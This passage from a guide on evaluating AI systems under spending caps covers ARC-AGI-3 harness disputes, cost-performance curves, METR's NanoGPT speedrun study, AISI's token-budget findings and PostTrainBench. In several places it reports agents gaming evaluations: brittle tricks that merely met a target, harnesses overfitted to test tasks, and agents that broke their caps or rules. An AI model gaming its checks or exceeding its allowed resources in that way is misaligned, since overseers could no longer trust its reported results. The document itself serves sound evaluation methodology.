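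Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that completed only the first four levels, each with twice the human number of actions, would score 25% on each of them and 25% × 10/15, or about 17%, overall. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score very low.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can reason for an hour or run a thousand calculations between two moves without losing points. So the score measures how much experience of the game a system needs, and ARC Prize reports the money spent separately. A harness can therefore help a lot by improving how the system plans between moves.

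### Why the human baseline changed

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. ARC Prize replaced it with the median in April 2026 because, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one unlucky guess could dominate the score with so tight a baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way of knowing which option was right, and those who chose wrong could no longer match the lowest count, however well they played afterwards.

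ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, but kept the maximum for the whole game at 100%. Under the old limit, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because the other levels couldn't make up for the weak one. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is a small change, although the best model at the time scored only 0.5%.

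The median covers only the people who completed the level. If four of 12 people complete it, ARC Prize ranks those four and uses the third as the median. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which is much harder than matching a typical player. In one public game, only two of the 12 people who tried it finished. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

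### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize wanted the official scores to reflect a model's general ability, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. Its report names two ways such people can raise a score.

Task-specific overfitting happens when developers prepare a system for the exact games it will play, and testing on hidden games prevents it. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem with a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

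In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare a system for this type of game. They may train it on thousands of imitations or write a harness with strategies that suit the format. As with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, hiding the test games doesn't prevent this.

An early experiment showed that a special harness can help much more on some games than on others. Researchers developed harnesses with access to only three games, and ARC Prize then tested them on all 25 public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. So the model could read the grid and send valid moves, and a suitable strategy was enough to win some games but not others.

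ARC Prize chose the strictest rule for its official leaderboard. It gave every model the same short prompt, telling the model only that it was playing a game, that it should try to win and how to send its moves. Models got no tools, and providers could not add their own harnesses. Harness builders could report their results on a separate community leaderboard.

Scores there vary widely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% for an adapted version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and 95.3% for a "Human Intelligence Harness" into which ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It reached 99% with two Claude models,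 though any game that scored below 80 was run again with the stronger model, and the better result counted.

These scores come from the public games, so we can't tell how much would carry over to hidden ones. ARC Prize's contest is better evidence, because entrants build systems for this type of game without seeing the games used for scoring. The best entry in a small 2025 preview contest scored 12.58%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the group behind that entry, Tufa Labs, won this year's contest with 72.56%. Purpose-built systems can evidently do well on new games of a familiar kind. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting, though it would be good engineering for a customer who needed a system to play that kind of game.

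### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. The table shows what happened over the next six months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | Semi-private | 0.5% |
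| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | Public | 13.3% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Even the official conditions were not completely fixed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward from turn to turn. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test that model at only one level of reasoning effort, so 30.2% may not be its best possible score.

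The dispute began with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had been puzzled that a model able to finish a Pokémon game did so badly on simple two-dimensional puzzles, and it found two causes in the official harness.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could lose the moves from which it had learned the rules.

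OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises older material when the record gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. Because the penalty is squared, taking about 40% fewer actions would have been enough to raise the score this much if the model had completed the same levels both times. But it also completed more levels, including all six in a game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

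We can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, although news reports said that OpenAI's 38.3% beat Claude's 30.2%. OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Claude's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's report describes the public games as easier, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones under the official harness.

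In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its "Standard" harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and keeps the notes the model chooses to carry forward. Its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are the two settings OpenAI recommended. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

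| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

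Astra scored higher and cost less in the provider's harness at every level of effort. With reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher in that harness than in the standard one at full effort. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as it did at low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason in private writes more of its working in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

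The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean little, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more than $17,000.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in the provider's harness at maximum effort. Once a leading model had worked out a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when the models won.

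Several models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column without naming the harness, so the column mixes results from different tests. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the score from the provider's harness, while its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from ARC Prize's own harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also used the provider's harness.

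### Whether the minimal harness was fair

OpenAI argues that the official harness left out an ordinary feature of the product. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Any developer who pays for access to the model can turn them on. Under the principle in the law on contractors, a test of the product should include them.

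The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize says it tries to give human and AI players the same conditions, and the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the only condition in which every provider's model gets the same interface. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to win these games using only its own notes. Another advantage is that the tester can inspect all of a common harness, whereas ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system stores between moves.

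But identical software doesn't affect every model equally. A model trained to rely on stored reasoning loses more in a minimal harness than one trained to write good notes. It was also unclear whether the official conditions had been equal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one question was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

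Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's case. He allowed general settings available to every customer and "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3", but ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

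This line between the provider's harness and a harness written for the test is sensible, but it depends partly on why a company built a feature, which outsiders can't easily check. A provider may improve a general feature with a particular benchmark in mind because it knows its customers read about that benchmark. A harness rule also can't remove the effects of any earlier training on similar games, which would be present with either harness.

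Astra's 99.9% is the better estimate of what a developer using OpenAI's recommended settings would get on these games, while its 62.7% is better for comparing it with models that ran under the same conditions. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is misleading because the harness changed along with the model. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published that comparison itself. It gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison, which is still an eightfold rise in under two months.

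ARC Prize now plans to report both conditions with clear labels, which seems the best solution when a tester can afford two runs. A tester who can afford only one should choose the condition that fits the claim being tested. The clinic wants to evaluate a product, so it should use the supplier's standard package. This makes the tester depend on the supplier for instructions. For example, when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a setup guide for the Codex harness. The clinic's tester should ask for the same guide that customers get and record any extra advice.

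### Harnesses that agents rewrite

Developers can now have an AI agent revise their system's harness instead of doing it by hand. In this process, called harness evolution, the agent studies records of earlier attempts, rewrites the prompts, tools or memory, and tries again. Scores often rise, but some of the rise may come only from the repeated attempts at the tasks.

To separate these effects, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with plain repetition, allowing five rounds of each on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When the agents could check their answers with the benchmark's own tests, five independent attempts with an unchanged harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, averaged over three models, while harness evolution solved 79.0%. Without those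 checks, harness evolution scored 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% from a single attempt with the original harness.

They then evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after. The rewritten harnesses apparently contained tricks for particular tasks. A developer who uses the same benchmark to evolve a harness and to report its score is therefore likely to overstate the improvement.

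The method worked much better on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where the agent could take up to 2,000 actions and rewrite its harness while playing. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3% with a fixed harness that experts had designed for visual reasoning. It averaged 59.3% when it could rewrite its notes, and 77.5% when it could also write new tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1% to 38.2% with the full set of changes. Some of the new tools compared successive frames or kept track of routes through a game.

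Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and give more detailed feedback. The gains are real progress within each game, but each harness was for a single game, so they don't show that a rewritten harness would help in another. The budget also limited actions rather than computation, so the agents that rewrote their harness may have used more computation for reasoning.

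Whether an improvement to the harness counts as developer help depends on who made it and when. If developers evolve the harness on similar tasks before the test, they are helping the system, and the rule for a harness written for the test applies. If the system rewrites its own harness after the test starts, it is learning, which is what the test is meant to measure. The clinic's software could revise its own prompts after reading the 200 records, as long as the cost comes out of the $500. The tester should freeze the harness before scoring, because an agent that could see which of its answers were right would otherwise learn from the withheld test.

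## Measuring performance against spending

The clinic's test gives a system's score after spending $500. It doesn't show whether the system would have scored nearly as well with $200, or much better with $1,000. To find out, the tester needs the score curve, s(x), which gives a system's score after spending x.

A July 2026 taxonomy by METR derives most of the usual measures from two such curves, sₐ(x) for an AI agent and sₕ(x) for people doing the same work. Spending can be measured in dollars, hours or tokens, but both curves must use the same unit. Dollars usually work best, because people don't use tokens, and an agent's hour and a person's hour cost very different amounts.

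### Two curves that cross

Suppose the clinic wants to find the mistakes in its old records and can pay for either an AI agent or a freelance coder. The score is the percentage of mistakes found. The agent can recognise only 60% of the mistakes but works quickly, so every $100 spent halves the number of recognisable mistakes it has yet to find. The coder can recognise all the mistakes but needs $600 to halve the number remaining.

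$$s_a(x) = 60\,(1 - 2^{-x/100}) \qquad s_h(x) = 100\,(1 - 2^{-x/600})$$

| Spending | Agent | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | 11% |
| $200 | 45% | 21% |
| $600 | 59% | 50% |
| $1,200 | 60% | 75% |
| $1,800 | 60% | 88% |

With a cap of $200, the agent finds more than twice as many mistakes as the coder, but with a cap of $1,200, the coder finds a quarter more than the agent. A tester who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong general conclusion from a correct result.

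The next table gives the main measures. In the formulas, b is a fixed budget, t is a target score, and s⁻¹(t) is the least spending that reaches t.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | sₐ(b) | At $200, 45% for the agent and 21% for the coder |
| Spending at fixed score | sₐ⁻¹(t) | To find 45%, $200 for the agent and about $520 for the coder |
| Score at the plateau | sₐ(x) at the point where more spending adds little | 58% for the agent and 91% for the coder, if "little" means under one point per $100 |
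| Human-relative cost | sₕ⁻¹(t) / sₐ⁻¹(t) | 520/200, or 2.6, at a target of 45% |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest x at which sₐ(x) ≥ sₕ(x) | About $790 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending, which is enough if the curve has flattened by that point. The spending needed to reach a fixed score is undefined when a system never reaches that score, as the agent never reaches 70%. Continual-ARC's budget score avoids this problem by counting a failure as if it had used the whole allowance. The plateau depends on how small a gain the tester treats as negligible, and finding it can be expensive. By the table's definition, the coder's curve doesn't flatten until about $2,070.

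A human-relative cost above 1 means the agent is cheaper than a person. The ratio usually changes with the target, and in the example it falls from 3.1 for finding 30% of the mistakes to 1.3 for finding 59%. (ARC-AGI-3's score for a level is the square of this ratio, with actions in place of dollars.) The ratio can still be calculated when an agent beats people at every budget, but the expenditure horizon can't, because the two curves never cross. The horizon is also unstable when the curves have similar slopes, since a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

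### Why agents often lead early and fall behind later

The clinic example follows a model that Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, propose for AI research. They compare an agent to a cheap robot that picks apples fast but can't reach the top of the tree. If the owner spends xₐ on the robot and xₕ on a person, the share of apples left is

$$\lambda e^{-r_h x_h - r_a x_a} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_h x_h}$$

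where λ is the share within the robot's reach and each r is the rate at which that picker finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can. In the clinic, λ is 0.6.

At the expenditure horizon of $790, the agent and the human coder have each found about 60% of the mistakes. The model implies that spending another $790 would raise the coder's share to 84% but would raise the agent's by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

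It also implies that the clinic should use both. It should start with the agent and switch to the coder after about $290, when spending another dollar on the agent would find no more mistakes than spending it on the coder. Finding 75% of the mistakes this way costs about $855, compared with $1,200 for the coder alone. METR calls the difference, about $345 here, the expenditure saving. The clinic would probably find this figure more useful than the $790, but the saving depends on the coder working through the remaining mistakes at the usual rate.

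In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) thinks this shape is common. Broadly, agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, and there are relatively few tasks that they can do only at a higher cost. Spending more on an agent therefore tends to stop improving its performance after some point.

### From RE-Bench to the NanoGPT speedrun

The best-known early crossing comes from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks on which agents did better than human experts at small budgets and worse at large ones. Cunningham and Shetty cite this result as roughly the shape their model predicts. Those agents are long out of date, and in July 2026, METR (2026) tried to find the crossing for newer ones and express it in dollars.

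METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From that history, METR could estimate how much an improvement costs when people make it.

Two prolific contributors told METR that they had spent about 140 hours on six changes that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind every contribution, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six changes with known hours. The adjusted estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR priced at roughly $2,500.

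Six models then worked alone on the record from March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each had up to $10,000, five days and 32 H100s for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the promising solutions at least 40 times each to rule out lucky results. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

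Those figures depend heavily on the price of human work, as METR's own check shows for the two best models.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the size of the improvement at the crossing should vary less than the dollar figure. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives an improvement for Opus 4.8 of 1.3% at the middle price and 1.4% at the highest, but only 0.12% at the lowest. So the argument holds if METR has priced human work correctly or too low, but fails if its price is much too high. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the hours, since contributors also spent uncounted time reading and discussing.

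The project's maintainer also judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping at the first check that happened to meet the target. However, the starting record already contained some AI-made improvements, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder pointed out that the study left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study's horizons are best read as a record of what mid-2026 agents could do on one heavily optimised program.

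### The best model at each price

The ranking of two AI systems can reverse as the budget rises, just as it can between an agent and a person. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 82 computer-use tasks, such as editing slides and filling in forms, and worked out how each would have scored under various limits on spending per task.

Qwen3.8-Flash was the best model at the lowest budgets. As the budget rose, the best model became GLM-5.3-Flash, then Gemini 3.8 Flash, and finally GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 60.5 points at an average of about $0.38 a task. Astra scored 75.7 at about $15.26, which is about 15 points more for about 40 times the cost. Someone with a thousand routine forms to fill in should probably use the cheaper model and check its work, but might be happy to pay $15 for help with one important contract.

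The models ranked differently under time limits, with Astra ahead at most limits. This evidence is weaker because Zhou and colleagues did not control for queues at the providers or for how many tasks ran at once. Still, buyers may need different models depending on whether they are short of time or money.

Low resource use means little without the score, because a program that gives up immediately would use less than any system that attempts the task. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 tasks. NanoBot did better on 18 of them when the comparison included time and memory as well as results. But on ten of those 18, both systems failed and NanoBot only used fewer resources.

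Some researchers combine score and spending into one number. Evchenko, Vanschoren and colleagues (2021), in *Frugal Machine Learning*, looked for programs that could learn on a smartwatch, and defined a frugality score:

$$\text{frugality} = P - \frac{w}{1 + 1/R}$$

P is accuracy on a scale up to 1, R is the resources used, and w is the weight given to saving resources. The researchers found that the ranking of learning methods depended strongly on w. The ranking also depends on the unit used for R. A program that runs for one second loses half of w if R is in seconds, but 99.9% of w if R is in milliseconds, the unit they mainly used.

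The clinic has the same difficulty in choosing a weight. Suppose finding 1% of the mistakes is worth $10, and the clinic spends the best amount for each option. The agent brings a net benefit of about $250 and the coder about $10. If finding 1% is worth $50 instead, the coder brings about $2,620 and the agent $2,420. A published score that includes a weight is useful only to readers who would have chosen a similar one, so it's better to publish the curve and let readers apply their own weight.

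### Measuring efficiency in experiments

In AI research, a team's scarcest resource is often processor time for experiments rather than money, and a researcher who picks good experiments needs less of it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this skill experimental taste, and their *TasteVal* measures it on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model.

The human or model under test describes each experiment, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Because everyone uses the same agent, differences in score come mainly from which experiments they choose and what conclusions they draw. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

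Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They then calculate a compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needs to reach score } t}{\text{processor hours the model needs to reach } t}$$

Here t is the worse of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. This is the same measure as the human-relative cost, but in processor hours instead of dollars.

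The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison gives the experts some advantage, because the baseline is the best of about three attempts while the model's figure averages six runs per task. But the tasks had fast, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores.

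In the same set of runs, AI seemed to improve much faster by one measure than by another. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the ratio of their final scores to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

They can both be right because score curves flatten. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 10 hours and rises only to 55 by hour 40. A model that reaches 55 in 10 hours has a multiplier of 4, even if it finishes at only 58. Where curves are nearly flat, a slightly better score takes a great deal more processor time. The multiplier is therefore more useful to a laboratory that is short of processors, and the final score to one that needs the best possible result.

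### Counting every cost

TasteVal's cap covers processor time for experiments but not the tokens the model uses to think. That makes sense for measuring how well a model chooses experiments, but it lets a model make up for limited processor time by thinking more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes no gain. The total cost of a run rose by 53%, which a laboratory short of processors might accept but one short of money would not.

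Opus 5.5 was about twice as efficient as the experts in processor time, but the gap in dollars was much larger. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including the programming agent and the processor, and $9,123 with an expert, or about 32 times as much. Nearly all of the expert's cost was salary, since 40 processor hours cost only $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used.

In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of spending on most runs. If METR had counted only the cost of tokens, the agents would have looked three to ten times cheaper than they were. METR says its setup probably encouraged waste, because the agents had constant access to all 32 processors.

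METR left processors out of the human contributors' costs, which is slightly unfair to the agents. The two contributors it interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on processors and had 25 records between them, so they spent roughly $280 a record. Their labour came to about $3,500 a record at the wage METR used, so including processors would have raised the human cost by less than a tenth. Testers can leave out a small cost like this one, but they have to estimate it first to know whether it is small.

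The clinic should also add the cost of the staff time spent checking the agent's findings to the agent's spending. If checking costs $300, the agent's curve moves $300 to the right. The coder would then be ahead at budgets below about $480 and above about $730, and the agent would be ahead in between.

### When a cap understates ability

A test capped at $500 is enough for a clinic that has only $500 to spend. But it is a mistake to treat the capped score as the limit of what the system can do, and the mistake matters most in safety testing, where the real user may be an attacker with far more money than the tester.

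*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much published budgets leave out. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Models could submit an answer, keep working and resubmit, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right, and in the rest they received only an acknowledgement.

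The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
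| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budgets for the two software benchmarks above their usual levels would do little to improve scores. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for Terminal-Bench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they ran out of tokens.

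The two largest gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report margins of error of about 11 and 10 points for them, and their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain there amounts to fewer than two problems. They also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to know which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A user without an answer key can't pick the right answer out of a dozen, so even the 8.3-point gain is probably larger than ordinary use would produce.

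The effect is larger in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In an earlier study with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.

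AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and can use billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model would have failed, and a reader might have concluded that none of them had the skill.

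### How to tell whether a cap is binding

A cap is binding if the score would rise with a higher one. The simplest check is to look at the slope of the curve where it stops. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g = \frac{s(\text{cap}) - s(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Dividing by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts the gain from one doubling of the data into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 50% with 5 million tokens and 52% with 10 million, g is 2/0.301, or 6.6 points, and the cap is clearly limiting the score. Growth is described as weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

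A few late successes are enough to push g over that threshold, because these curves record the best answer so far and can never fall. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes out of 500 runs would be enough. A value of 6 is good evidence that the cap is binding, but a value of 1.2 may be due to chance.

Another check is to count how many runs stopped because they reached the token cap. On Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of the runs without feedback did, while on HealthBench none did. The check can also show that another rule ended the runs. On FrontierMath, 94% of the runs without feedback stopped because an automated judge had found three equivalent answers in a row. A different stopping rule might have changed the results of those runs, but a higher token cap would not have.

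A system's score can also depend on how it divides its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a success if any attempt was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42% with one attempt to 61% with ten. On FrontierMath, the average barely changed, and the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. So even when more tokens no longer improve the score from one long attempt, a larger budget might still help a system that uses it differently.

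If the cap is binding, the score is only a lower bound on what the system can do, and the tester should either raise the cap or report the result as a lower bound. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which are found by raising the limit until a model stops solving harder tasks. A tester may sometimes want a binding cap, because a low cap can separate strong systems that would all score near 100% with a higher one. AISI kept its 2.5 million limit in one report because the models would otherwise have succeeded too often for it to estimate a task length.

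### Announced budgets and early cut-offs

A tester can measure a system's score at $200 by giving it $200 and telling it that is the limit, or by giving it $1,200 and checking its score when it has spent the first $200. The second method is much cheaper because one long run shows the score at every level of spending up to $1,200, but the two methods can produce different scores.

A person with a week to write a report may spend the first day reading and have nothing written by evening, even though they could have produced a passable draft in a day if asked. Agents that plan ahead may behave similarly. METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the tester will score them, but admits that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

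The effect could matter for several of the results above. Zhou and colleagues applied their spending limits after the runs had finished, and scored any run whose full cost exceeded the limit as zero. A model told it had $1 to spend might have taken a shorter route or submitted partial work, so their curves probably understate what the models could do on small budgets. The models' ranking might also change if some are better than others at working within a limit.

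In TasteVal, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary by chance. That is sensible with 40 hours of processor time but may be wasteful with five. An expert's score five hours into a long run may therefore be lower than it would be in a five-hour test. The same applies to a model that is ahead of the expert, because its score is also taken partway through a run.

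A tester who can't afford a separate run for every budget can do one long run to plot the whole curve and one short run with an announced limit. If the short run scores about the same as the long run did after using the same resources, the rest of the curve is probably a fair guide to how the system would score under other announced limits. The clinic needs only one point on the curve, so its tester should tell the supplier's software that it has $500 and two days, as the clinic itself would.

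## Running the test and enforcing the caps

The tester has to enforce each cap during the test and check afterwards that the system didn't get round it, because a system that has been told it has $500 and two days can still use more. PostTrainBench, in which AI agents train other AI models, is a useful example because it reports its instructions, its costs and many of the ways in which agents broke the rules.

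A newly trained language model, called a base model, can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions or to answer in the requested form. Companies fix this with post-training, which is further training on examples and feedback. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *POSTTRAINBENCH*. Each agent got a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor, but no starter code, training data or human help. A full pass pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, which takes 28 sessions.

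In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model got none of 20 sample problems right. The agent started training on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it started again with 30,000 examples and scored 37.3%. The agent's own model charges for the session were $4.62.

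### What the agents achieved

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 23.2%. The makers' own post-trained versions of the same four models averaged 51.1%. The table also shows how the base models scored with no further training, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Base models | Base models with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models |
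|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
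| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives each benchmark a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

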